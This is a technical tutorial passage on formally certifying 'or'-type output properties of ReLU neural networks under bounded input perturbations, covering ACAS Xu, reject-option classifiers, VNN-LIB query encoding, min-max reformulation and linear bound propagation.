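# Certifying "A or B" output properties of neural networks under bounded input perturbations

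## The problem: every input in a ball, at least one condition on the output

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that checks systems against precise specifications. Verification is needed because a slight change to an input can make a network's output badly wrong, which is serious if the network is in a car or an aircraft.

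Verifying a network starts with defining the behavior required of it. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that defining which pictures show a dog in formulas is extremely hard, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a network. Other requirements can be stated precisely. For example, a classifier's answer should not change when the image changes slightly, or a lending decision should not depend on the applicant's gender.

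Some requirements of this kind contain an "or". A collision-avoidance system may have two acceptable manoeuvres in a given situation, and an image classifier may be allowed to decline to answer. For every input in the region, at least one of several conditions on the output must then hold, but which one holds may change from one input to the next. This freedom makes the proof awkward, because the fastest verifiers compute a lower bound on a single linear function of the output over the whole region.

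### Networks, balls and margins

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function. In a ReLU network, the hidden layers use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and the last layer usually has no activation function. The entries of a hidden layer are its neurons. A neuron is active when its input z is at least 0, so it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, so it outputs 0. For a fixed set of active neurons, the network's output is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so the network is piecewise linear. In a classifier, each output is the score of one class, and the prediction is normally the class with the highest score.

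The region of inputs is usually a perturbation ball. For a reference input x0 and a radius ε, the ball contains every input whose coordinates are all within ε of the corresponding coordinates of x0. It is a ball in the infinity norm, where the distance between two points is their largest coordinate difference, so it is a square in two dimensions and a cube in three. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each pixel change independently by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If the inputs have different units, such as feet and radians, a single radius makes little sense, and the natural region is a box in which each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit. The ball is the special case of a box with equal sides.

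Now take a linear condition on the outputs, such as "y3 is at least as large as y5". Its margin is a linear function of the outputs that is non-negative exactly when the condition holds, in this case y3 − y5. As a function of the input, g(x), the margin is only piecewise linear, because the ReLUs lie in between. The safe property is the statement about the outputs that should hold for every input in the ball. An "or" property with m conditions, or disjuncts, reads:

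for every x in the ball, g1(x) ≥ 0 or g2(x) ≥ 0 or … or gm(x) ≥ 0.

A verifier is a program that takes the network, the region and the property and tries to determine whether the property holds. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or produces a counterexample, an input in the region at which the property fails. When a complete verifier answers "not verified", a counterexample exists, but an incomplete verifier may give that answer only because its method was too coarse (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*).

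### "And" properties and "or" properties

Ordinary classification robustness is an "and" property because the right class must score higher than every other class. With ten classes, nine margins must all stay positive throughout the ball. A verifier can check each margin separately, since if the right class beats each wrong class at every point of the ball, it beats all of them at every point. Li and colleagues accordingly define robustness verification as a separate minimisation for each wrong class.

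An "or" cannot be split up in this way. For example, every whole number is even or odd, but whole numbers are neither all even nor all odd. A verifier that tries to prove each disjunct in turn for the whole ball will succeed only if a single disjunct holds everywhere in it. That condition is sufficient for the "or" property, but not necessary.

### Where "or" properties arise

The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had been using a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing it with 45 small ReLU networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total, and five outputs, one for each advisory (clear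 of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right). The best advisory is the one with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually pick the highest. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten properties for these networks, φ1 to φ10, and checks them with a solver of the same name.

Properties φ3 and φ4 both concern an intruder directly ahead. In φ3 it is flying towards the system's own aircraft, and in φ4 it is flying away but more slowly than that aircraft. In both cases "clear of conflict" would be the wrong advisory, so its score must never be the lowest. Leaving ties aside, this means that at least one of the other four advisories must have a lower score. Each property is therefore an "or" with four disjuncts, and the margin for each disjunct is the clear-of-conflict score minus the other advisory's score. The input region in φ3 is a box with very unequal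 sides, since the distance runs from 1,500 to 1,800 feet while the intruder's bearing stays within 0.06 radians of straight ahead.

Two of the other properties mix "and" with "or". Property φ7 rules out both strong turns when the vertical separation is large, so it needs one "or" property for strong left and another for strong right. Property φ8 requires that either clear of conflict or weak left have the lowest score. Equivalently, for each of the three remaining advisories, at least one of the two permitted ones must score no higher, which gives three "or" properties with two disjuncts each. Katz and colleagues proved φ3 and φ4 on all 42 networks they checked. Their solver ran out of time on φ7 and found a counterexample to φ8, an input at which the network disagreed with the original lookup table.

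MathWorks' more recent *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* groups φ3, φ4, φ7 and φ8 as the properties that leave the network more than one acceptable class. It multiplies the scores by −1, so "lowest" in the original paper becomes "highest" there. MathWorks also checked φ3 on all 45 networks and found it true for 42 and false for the three that Katz and colleagues had left out.

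Classifiers with a reject option lead to the same kind of property. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained image classifiers with an additional "abstain" output in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*. A perturbed image counts as a failure only if it is assigned to a wrong class, since abstaining counts as detecting the attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) require, for each wrong class k, that everywhere in the ball the score of the true class or of the abstain class be at least the score of k. This has the same form as φ8. Part of the ball may go to the true class and the rest to the abstain class, in which case neither disjunct holds throughout the ball. Baharlouei and colleagues propose using several abstain classes, and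 each additional class adds one disjunct.

Letting the classifier abstain weakens the requirement, but it is still hard to meet. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, Sheikholeslami and colleagues could prove their condition for about 36% of the images at a radius of 8/255, using a classifier that got about 44% of the unperturbed images right. A classifier that abstained on every input would satisfy the "or" trivially, so *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) counts a classifier as robust at an input only if it also classifies the unperturbed input correctly.

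An "or" can also connect conditions on two runs of the same network. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) considers an attacker who must add the same perturbation to two images. The attack fails if, for every permitted perturbation, the network still classifies the first image or the second correctly. This property holds even if each image has a perturbation that fools the network, as long as no single perturbation works on both.

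### A running example

A network with two inputs and three outputs is enough to show the difficulty. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie within ε of 0, so the reference input is (0, 0) and the perturbation ball is a square with sides of length 2ε. There is one hidden layer with three neurons, which compute ReLU(x1), ReLU(−x1) and ReLU(x2 + 2). The outputs are

y0 = ReLU(x2 + 2) − 2

y1 = 1 − 4·ReLU(x1)

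y2 = 1 − 4·ReLU(−x1)

The third neuron only serves to carry x2 through the hidden layer. For ε up to 2 its input x2 + 2 is never negative, so the neuron is always active and y0 is simply x2. The safe property is that y1 ≥ y0 or y2 ≥ y0 at every point of the square. In the language of classifiers, class 0 is the wrong answer, and at every point class 1 or class 2 must score at least as high as it does. The two margins are

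g1 = y1 − y0 = 1 − 4·ReLU(x1) − x2

g2 = y2 − y0 = 1 − 4·ReLU(−x1) − x2

We can find the true answer by considering the sign of x1. If x1 ≤ 0, then ReLU(x1) = 0 and ReLU(−x1) = −x1, so g1 = 1 − x2 and g2 = 1 + 4·x1 − x2, which is no larger than g1. If x1 > 0, then g2 = 1 − x2, and g1 = 1 − 4·x1 − x2 is smaller. In both cases the larger margin is 1 − x2. The property holds at a point exactly when the larger margin is non-negative, which means x2 ≤ 1. Since x2 goes up to ε, the property holds on the whole square exactly when ε ≤ 1.

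The individual disjuncts fail much sooner. The smallest value of g1 occurs at the corner x1 = x2 = ε and is 1 − 5ε. By symmetry g2 has the same smallest value, at the corner x1 = −ε, x2 = ε. Each disjunct therefore holds on the whole square only when ε ≤ 0.2. For any radius above 0.2 and up to 1, the "or" property is true and both of its disjuncts, as statements about the whole square, are false. A radius of 0.45 lies well inside this range:

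| Input (x1, x2) | y0 | y1 | y2 | g1 | g2 | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | −0.8 | 1 | −1.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| (−0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.55 | −1.25 | 0.55 |
| (0.45, −0.45) | −0.45 | −0.8 | 1 | −0.35 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

At this radius, g1 is negative on two ninths of the square, towards the right-hand edge, and g2 is negative on an equally large area towards the left-hand edge. The two areas do not overlap, so the property holds. It holds comfortably, since the minimum of the larger margin over the square is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. A verifier that checks each disjunct separately will still find a violation of each.

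### Why testing is not enough, and why exact proof is hard

Testing individual inputs cannot prove that a property holds throughout the region, because the region contains infinitely many inputs, though a single failing input disproves it. Suppose that the radius in the running example is 1.01. The property is then false, because it fails on the strip where x2 exceeds 1, which covers about half a percent of the square. A test with 100 random points misses this strip about 61% of the time. In a network with thousands of inputs, the failing region can be a tiny fraction of the ball, which makes it even harder to hit. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because faulty behaviour could still exist between the simulated points.

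The case analysis above was an exact proof that needed only two cases. In general, a network with N ReLUs can have up to 2^N patterns of active and inactive neurons (Swisa and Katz, 2025, *Learning to Split*). For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, this is about 10^90. Solvers do not have to visit them all. In the experiments of Katz and colleagues, the depth of nested case splits stayed well below 300. But there is good reason to think that no method can avoid an explosion on every network.

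The reason is that searching for a counterexample is NP-complete. Problems in NP are those for which a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete ones are the hardest among them. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves any NP-complete problem in time polynomial in the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. To show that verification is this hard, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. If q1, q2 and q3 are the three terms of a clause, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. A small ReLU network can therefore evaluate every clause and add up the results, and the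 3-SAT problem has a solution exactly when the sum can reach the number of clauses. Because network inputs can take any real value between 0 and 1, the construction needs extra neurons that force each input close to 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired two flaws in the original proof. It used a counterexample as the short certificate without showing that the counterexample could be written with a reasonable number of digits, and the step that forces inputs towards 0 or 1 was faulty. Their certificate instead records which ReLUs are active, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

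Strictly speaking, NP-completeness applies to the search for a counterexample. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes as coNP-complete. A complete verifier must be able to do both.

The hardness does not depend on carefully tuned weights that real training would never produce. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that it remains after a small amount of random noise is added to every weight and bias. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time for every network perturbed in this way. The result still starts from the worst possible network, and Soltanalian states that it does not show typical trained networks to be hard.

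Approximating the answer is also hard. According to Li and colleagues, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify any constant fraction, such as half, of the largest radius at which the network is robust. Fast verifiers therefore keep soundness and give up completeness. They compute a lower bound on a margin, which may be well below the margin's true minimum, so they leave some true properties unproved.

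## Writing the property as a query and as a min-max problem

Most verifiers take the property as a file of logical constraints, which bound-based verifiers then turn into a minimisation problem. The file has to contain the negation of the safe property, and a mistake in negating it can make a true property look false or, worse, a false one look proved.

### The counterexample query

The constraints in the file describe the failure that the solver should look for. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the usual form of a query: a network N, a condition P on the input, and a condition Q on the output, where Q is the negation of the desired property. The solver searches for an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. If it finds one, it returns SAT ("satisfiable"), and x is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, it returns UNSAT, and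 the desired property holds. This works because a formula is true in every case exactly when its negation is true in none, which the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses as its starting point for proving properties of networks.

Negating a property changes "for every input" to "there is an input", swaps "and" with "or" by De Morgan's laws, and flips each comparison to its opposite, so ≥ becomes <. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a compiler that makes these changes automatically. For example, it turns the negation of "x ≥ 7 and y < 3" into "x < 7 or y ≥ 3".

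Their compiler rejects specifications that nest "there is" inside "for every" (or the reverse), because solvers can only search for an input that satisfies some constraints. An "or" property can be written without this nesting, even though it means that for every input there is a disjunct that holds. The disjuncts form a finite list, so one can join them with "or", and no second search is necessary.

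In the running example, the safe property is that y1 ≥ y0 or y2 ≥ y0 at every point of the square. A counterexample is therefore a point of the square where y1 < y0 and y2 < y0. In VNN-LIB, the standard file format for such queries, the file for a radius of 0.45 looks like this:

```
; the perturbation ball
(assert (>= X_0 -0.45))
(assert (<= X_0 0.45))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.45))
(assert (<= X_1 0.45))
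; both disjuncts fail
(assert (< Y_1 Y_0))
(assert (< Y_2 Y_0))
```

The operator comes before its arguments, and a semicolon starts a comment. The solver must satisfy all the assertions at the same input, so putting them on separate lines works as an "and". VNN-LIB numbers its variables from 0, so `X_0` and `X_1` are the inputs x1 and x2, while the outputs keep their numbers. The correct answer for this file is UNSAT.

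Now suppose that class 1 were the only acceptable answer. This is ordinary robustness, and the safe property would be that y1 ≥ y0 and y1 ≥ y2. A single line with an "or" then replaces the last two assertions:

```
; some other class beats class 1
(assert (or (< Y_1 Y_0) (< Y_1 Y_2)))
```

The answer is now SAT. One counterexample is (0.45, 0.45), where y1 is −0.8 and both other scores are higher. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, uses the same convention. In its 2025 rules, specifications define counterexamples, and robustness has to be written as a disjunction over the other classes (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

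An "or" property is therefore simpler to write as a query file than ordinary robustness. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) says that verifiers typically restrict the output condition to an "and" of linear constraints. The query for an "or" property with any number of disjuncts meets this restriction. For such a verifier, ordinary robustness must be split into separate queries, one for each wrong class. These queries are easy, however, because each has only one output constraint, whereas the query for an "or" property has several that must hold at the same input.

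Implications lead to "or" properties too, since "if A then B" means "not A, or B". *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) gives the example of a network that sorts images of clothing into ten classes. Whenever it classifies an image as a coat, the pullover score should be no lower than the sneaker score. A counterexample is an image for which the coat score is at least as high as each of the nine others and the pullover score is lower than the sneaker score. The query is an "and" of ten constraints, so the safe property is an "or" with ten disjuncts.

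### How the file goes wrong

The simplest error is forgetting to negate the property. If the output condition in the first file reads `(or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0))`, the solver searches for an input that satisfies the property. It can return (0, 0), where y0 is 0 and both other scores are 1, and a user who expects counterexamples will mistake this input for one and conclude that the property is false.

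If the negation flips the comparisons but leaves the "or" in place, the result, `(or (< Y_1 Y_0) (< Y_2 Y_0))`, is the query for a stronger property, that both disjuncts hold everywhere. At a radius of 0.45, the solver can return (0.45, 0.45), where the first disjunct fails but the second holds. In both of these cases, checking the outputs would expose the mistake.

Putting an "and" where an "or" belongs is more dangerous, because a false property can appear to be proved, with no counterexample to inspect. Take ordinary robustness for class 1 again, with a radius of 0.1, and suppose the query contains `(< Y_1 Y_0)` and `(< Y_1 Y_2)` as two separate assertions. The solver then looks for an input at which both other classes beat class 1. It returns UNSAT, because the margin of class 1 over class 0 never falls below 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But class 1 is not robust, since at (0.1, 0) it scores 0.6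 and class 2 scores 1.

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) adds to the confusion by using the output condition to define the "safe zone(s)", the opposite of the competition's convention. Its example is a cruise-control network whose output, the acceleration, should stay between −3 and 1. If someone gave those limits to a competition tool as the output condition, the tool would report a violation if it found any input with an acceptable acceleration. The right condition for the tool is that the acceleration is below −3 or above 1. The paper also says that a specification can join several safe zones with "or", but that verification should succeed only if all the output conditions hold, which would turn the "or" into an "and".

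Image classifiers often rescale pixels before passing them to the network. The input constraints in a VNN-LIB file can refer only to the numbers that enter the network, so they must account for this rescaling. The sample specification by Shriver and colleagues for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, subtracts a mean of 0.2860 from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation of 0.3530, so the radius must be divided by 0.3530 too. A radius of 8/255, about 0.031, becomes 0.089. Without this step, the verifier would check a ball with only about a third of the intended radius. The compiler of Daggitt and colleagues lets users state the property in the original units and derives the constraints on the network's inputs.

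### VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0

Early verifiers had their own input formats, and some, including Reluplex, had hard-coded properties. Shriver and colleagues wrote a translation tool for 13 verifiers and found that it raised their support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%. VNN-LIB was developed to solve the same problem by giving all tools a common input. It leaves the network in an ONNX file, a widely used exchange format for trained models, and puts the property in a separate file, using notation from SMT-LIB, the standard language for general-purpose logic solvers.

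Version 1.0 became the competition's format without a precise definition. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that it had no formal syntax, so solvers implemented incompatible variants. Demarchi and colleagues, for instance, allow two names for each entry of a multi-dimensional input. In a 28 × 28 image, the pixel with row index 2 and column index 3 can be either `X_2-3` or `X_59`. Version 1.0 also had no semantics, meaning no rule for deriving the exact mathematical problem from a file. Without one, nobody can prove that a solver or a translation tool is correct. The format had no way to specify whether a problem used real numbers or the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, so comparing two networks meant merging them first and verifying a model that nobody would deploy.

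*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in May 2026. A 2.0 file begins with the version number, then declares each network, giving a name, number type and shape for every input and output, and ends with the assertions. The running example would need one network with two input entries and three output entries. Its assertions would stay the same, except that the index would go in square brackets after the variable's name instead of after an underscore.

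The formal semantics define a query as satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all its assertions true. Roy and colleagues checked the whole definition in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing, so they list the few things VNN-LIB needs from a model format and define everything else in terms of that list. A new ONNX release requires a new entry for each item on the list but no new version of VNN-LIB.

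The type rules require both sides of a comparison to have the same number type, with no automatic conversion. Many solvers treat a network as a function on real numbers although it will run in floating-point arithmetic, so their proofs may not hold for the network as it runs. Version 2.0 allows this treatment only if the query explicitly gives its variables the type "real".

A file can now also declare several networks and state that two of them are the same model, or that they share a structure but have different weights, as happens when someone compresses a network. The solver can then reuse results from one network when it analyzes the other. Files can also constrain the values of hidden layers. None of these changes prevents a reversed property. The semantics define what SAT means, but a file that contains the safe property instead of its negation is still well formed and correctly typed.

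### Ties

The exact negation of y1 ≥ y0 is the strict inequality y1 < y0. Many published queries use ≤ instead, including the sample 1.0 file that Roy and colleagues print. Many solvers rely on linear programming, which handles only non-strict inequalities.

The two versions differ only where scores tie. If no input satisfies the non-strict query, at least one margin is strictly positive at every input, so the safe property holds. Using ≤ is therefore sound, but it can produce counterexamples that do not violate the original property. In the running example with a radius of exactly 1, the property is true, yet all three outputs equal 1 at the point (0, 1). This point satisfies y1 ≤ y0 and y2 ≤ y0, so a solver would return SAT for the non-strict query and UNSAT for the strict one.

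Whether such a tie matters depends on the system around the network. A program that breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered class would wrongly choose class 0 here. An author can exclude this by requiring y1 > y0 or y2 > y0, and the exact negation of that property is the non-strict query.

### From the "or" to a single number

Verifiers that compute bounds need a number whose sign decides the question. To get it, take the largest margin at each input and then look for the input where this largest margin is smallest. Write B for the perturbation ball and G(x) for the largest of the m margins, G(x) = max(g1(x), …, gm(x)). The equivalence is:

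for every x in B, some gi(x) ≥ 0   exactly when   min over x in B of G(x) ≥ 0.

At a single input x, the "or" holds exactly when G(x) ≥ 0, because the largest of finitely many numbers is non-negative exactly when at least one of them is.

Next, G has a smallest value on the ball. A ReLU network is a continuous function of its input, so each margin is continuous, and so is G, as the maximum of finitely many margins. The ball is a bounded set in finitely many dimensions, and it is closed because it includes its boundary. By the extreme value theorem, G therefore attains its minimum at some point x* in the ball.

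If the "or" holds throughout the ball, it holds at x*, so the minimum G(x*) is non-negative. Conversely, if the minimum is non-negative, then G(x) ≥ G(x*) ≥ 0 for every x in the ball, so the "or" holds throughout the ball. If the minimum is negative, x* is a counterexample.

Continuity and a closed input region matter most for the strict version, in which some margin must be greater than 0. If the square in the running example has radius 1 and excludes its boundary, the largest margin, 1 − x2, is positive at every point but comes arbitrarily close to 0, so it has no positive lower bound. On a closed ball, a continuous largest margin attains its minimum, so if it is positive everywhere, its minimum is also positive.

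In the running example, the min-max value is 1 − ε, which is 0.55 at a radius of 0.45. Checking each disjunct separately reverses the order of the two operations, minimising each margin first and then taking the larger result. This gives 1 − 5ε, or −1.25 at the same radius. The reversed order can never give a larger value, so passing the separate check is sufficient but not necessary for the property to hold.

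The min-max value also measures how far the network is from violating the property. With a value of 0.55, y0 could increase by up to 0.55 at every input without breaking the property. Rescaling the margins changes the size of the value but not its sign. For example, doubling every margin doubles the value.

A linear program solver cannot minimise a maximum directly, so one adds a variable t and minimises it subject to the constraint that every margin is at most t. At the optimum, t equals the largest margin. Banerjee and Singh do this for two linear functions of the perturbation and prove that their "or" holds for every permitted perturbation exactly when the smallest t is non-negative. They apply the result to linear lower bounds on a network's margins, because the margins themselves are not linear.

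### When a disjunct is itself an "and"

Some specifications nest the two connectives. Suppose that disjunct i requires several conditions at once, with margins gi1, gi2 and so on. It holds at an input exactly when the smallest of these margins is non-negative. This smallest margin is again a continuous function, so it can take the place of gi in the proof above. The safe property then holds exactly when

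min over x in B of max over i of min over j of gij(x) ≥ 0.

How easy the property is to check depends on its outermost connective. If the property is an "and" of several "or"s, the outermost operation on the margins is a minimum, and the verifier can swap it with the minimum over perturbed inputs without changing the result. It can therefore check each "or" separately. It can't split an outer "or" this way, because the outermost operation is then a maximum, and swapping a maximum with a minimum can change the result.

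The usual remedy is to rewrite the formula with the distributive law. "(A and B) or (C and D)" is equivalent to "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)". Each bracket in the new formula is a clause, and a formula that joins clauses by "and" is in conjunctive normal form. Negating this formula turns each clause into an "and" of constraints and joins the results by "or", which gives disjunctive normal form. The tool of Shriver and colleagues negates the property, puts the resulting query in disjunctive normal form and creates one verification problem per disjunct.

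The drawback is the number of clauses. Each clause takes one condition from every group, so an "or" of n groups with m conditions each expands into m^n clauses. Three groups of 10 conditions give 1,000 clauses. VNN-LIB allows "and" and "or" to be nested freely, so the file can stay short, but a tool that requires a normal form still has to expand it. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) mentions an alternative, DPLL(T), which picks alternatives during a logical search and checks each choice with a numerical solver. Another option, covered in a later section, is to build the formula into the network as extra layers.

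### The reject option: 100 clauses or 9

A better formulation often avoids most of the expansion. For example, a classifier with a reject option might have 10 classes plus "abstain". Written literally, its safe property is that either the true class or "abstain" scores at least as high as all 10 other outputs. Each side of the "or" has 10 conditions, so the expansion gives 10 × 10 = 100 clauses with two conditions each.

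Baharlouei and colleagues instead write one clause for each of the 9 wrong classes k, requiring the larger of the two accepted scores to be at least the score of k. If all nine clauses hold, the accepted output with the larger score has the highest score overall, so one of the two groups holds. Conversely, if either group holds, so do all nine clauses. These nine clauses can therefore replace the original 100, since the other 91 follow from them. The same reformulation reduces property φ8 of ACAS Xu from 16 clauses to the three in the previous section.

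The reformulation's advantage grows quickly with the number of abstain outputs. With four abstain outputs, there are five groups of 13 conditions, so the literal expansion has 13^5 = 371,293 clauses. The reformulation still has nine clauses, each with five disjuncts.

The redundant clauses can also produce false counterexamples. In the running example, "class 1 or class 2 has the highest score" expands into four clauses, of which only "y1 ≥ y0 or y2 ≥ y0" is needed. Another clause, "y1 ≥ y2 or y2 ≥ y1", is always true, but a query with non-strict inequalities negates it to "y1 ≤ y2 and y2 ≤ y1", which holds whenever the two acceptable classes tie. They tie at the reference input (0, 0), so a solver would report that input as a counterexample even though both classes beat class 0 there.

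A third clause, "y1 ≥ y0 or y2 ≥ y1", is true but holds by a smaller margin. At a radius of 0.45, its min-max value is 0.275, reached at x1 = 0.06875 and x2 = 0.45. That is half the essential clause's value of 0.55. A verifier with imprecise bounds might prove the essential clause but fail to prove this unnecessary one.

### How verified classifiers with a reject option bound the property

Sheikholeslami and colleagues train the classifier and its abstain output together so that the trained network is easy to verify. They build on interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron from the bounds of the previous layer. The training objective has a term for unperturbed images, a term for classifying perturbed images correctly, and a term for the "or" property. This last term is the smaller of two losses, one for choosing the true class and one for abstaining,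 evaluated at the perturbation that makes this smaller loss as large as possible.

To verify one wrong class, the method needs a lower bound on the min-max value of its clause. The derivation in Baharlouei and colleagues, which covers any number of abstain classes, has three steps:

1. At any input, the largest margin equals the largest weighted average of the margins, where the weights λ are non-negative and sum to 1. The best choice puts all the weight on the largest margin.
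2. Using the same weights for the whole ball, instead of choosing new ones at each input, can only lower the result.
3. Replacing the values that the last hidden layer can really take by the box of its interval limits can only lower the result further.

For fixed weights, the remaining problem is to minimize a linear function over a box. This is easy because each hidden neuron can be set to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if the coefficient is negative. Any weights give a valid bound, so a search for good weights can stop at any time and still give a sound result.

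Weighting the margins can prove an "or" that checking each margin separately cannot. For example, a network with one hidden neuron h between 0 and 1 might have margins 1 − 2h and 2h − 0.5. Their separate minima are −1 and −0.5, so neither disjunct holds everywhere. With weights of one half each, h cancels and the average is always 0.25, so at least one margin is always positive. Averaging helps when the same neuron lowers one margin and raises another.

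With one abstain class, there are two disjuncts and only one free weight. As this weight moves from 0 to 1, the coefficient of each hidden neuron changes sign at most once, and the best weight is at one of these sign changes or at 0 or 1. According to Baharlouei and colleagues, the 2021 method of Sheikholeslami and colleagues finds the exact optimum by sorting and comparing values, in time proportional to n log n for n neurons in the last hidden layer. This method does not extend to several abstain classes, so Baharlouei and colleagues improve the weights iteratively in that case. At each step, they find the worst point of the box for the current weights, then shift weight towards the disjuncts with larger margins at that point. The computation required grows only linearly with the number of abstain classes.

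They also replace the intervals with β-CROWN, a verifier that uses linear bounds and splits the problem into cases, and optimise the weights together with β-CROWN's parameters. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, converted from error rates to percentages of images.

| Network and bounds | Radius | Unperturbed images classified correctly | Condition proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstain class, IBP | 8/255 | 49.5% | 31.6% |
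| One abstain class, IBP | 8/255 | 44.4% | 36.4% |
| Several abstain classes, IBP | 8/255 | 43.3% | 38.6% |
| Several abstain classes, β-CROWN | 8/255 | 43.3% | 42.5% |
| No abstain class, IBP | 16/255 | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| One abstain class, IBP | 16/255 | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| Several abstain classes, IBP | 16/255 | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| Several abstain classes, β-CROWN | 16/255 | 33.8% | 37.2% |

Part of the improvement over the rows without an abstain class comes from the weaker condition. In the last row, the condition is proved for 37.2% of the images, but the network classifies only 33.8% correctly without perturbation. So for at least 3.4% of the images, the condition is proved even though the network abstains on the original image.

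Baharlouei and colleagues also list a success rate of 60.3% for a standard attack on their method at a radius of 8/255, which is hard to reconcile with the table. An attack can succeed only on images without a proof, and at this radius those make up at most 57.5% of the images. The error on unperturbed images also differs slightly between the two results, so they may come from different networks.

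Adding more abstain classes does not always help. Without a correction, several of them capture the same perturbed images, and a small network with ten abstain classes did worse on CIFAR-10 than one with a single abstain class. Baharlouei and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training when the average weight λ of an abstain class falls below a threshold. With the penalty, performance stayed nearly the same from four to twenty abstain classes.

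For the same trained network, moving from IBP to β-CROWN adds 3.9 percentage points at the smaller radius and 1.8 at the larger. The running example shows one way intervals lose information. At a radius of 0.45, the hidden neurons h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 0.45, and the third, h3, lies between 1.55 and 2.45. The margins are g1 = 3 − 4·h1 − h3 and g2 = 3 − 4·h2 − h3. The box allows all three neurons to be at their upper limits together, where both margins are 3 − 1.8 − 2.45 = −1.25. Every weighted average of the margins is then also −1.25, so no choice of weights improves on checking the disjuncts separately. In the real network, h1 and h2 are never both positive, because they are ReLU(x1) and ReLU(−x1). A bound can use this fact only if it refers back to the input x1.

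## Computing a linear lower bound for each margin

Interval bounds record how large each hidden neuron can become, but not which inputs make it large. Linear bound propagation keeps this information by bounding each margin with a linear function of the input. For a margin g, it computes a vector L, with one entry per input coordinate, and a number b such that

g(x) ≥ L·x + b   for every x in the perturbation ball.

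The lower bound is linear, so it is easy to minimise over the ball. If its minimum is non-negative, the margin is non-negative everywhere in the ball, and so the corresponding disjunct holds there.

### Two lines for each ReLU

Let z be the input of a hidden neuron, and suppose that z stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u throughout the ball. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. Both cases are already linear. The remaining neurons, with l < 0 < u, are the unstable ones, and for these the method places one straight line above the ReLU and one below it:

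αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line is the chord joining the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). It lies above the ReLU because the ReLU is convex. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. It never rises above the ReLU because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

For example, if l = −1 and u = 3, the chord is 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0 it equals 0.75, while the ReLU is 0. The gap between the chord and the ReLU is always widest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l).

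### Substituting backwards

A margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. To get a lower bound, we replace each output with a positive coefficient by its lower line and each output with a negative coefficient by its upper line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. The resulting bound is linear in that layer's inputs, which are linear in the previous layer's outputs. Repeating this step for each earlier layer gives a lower bound that is linear in x.

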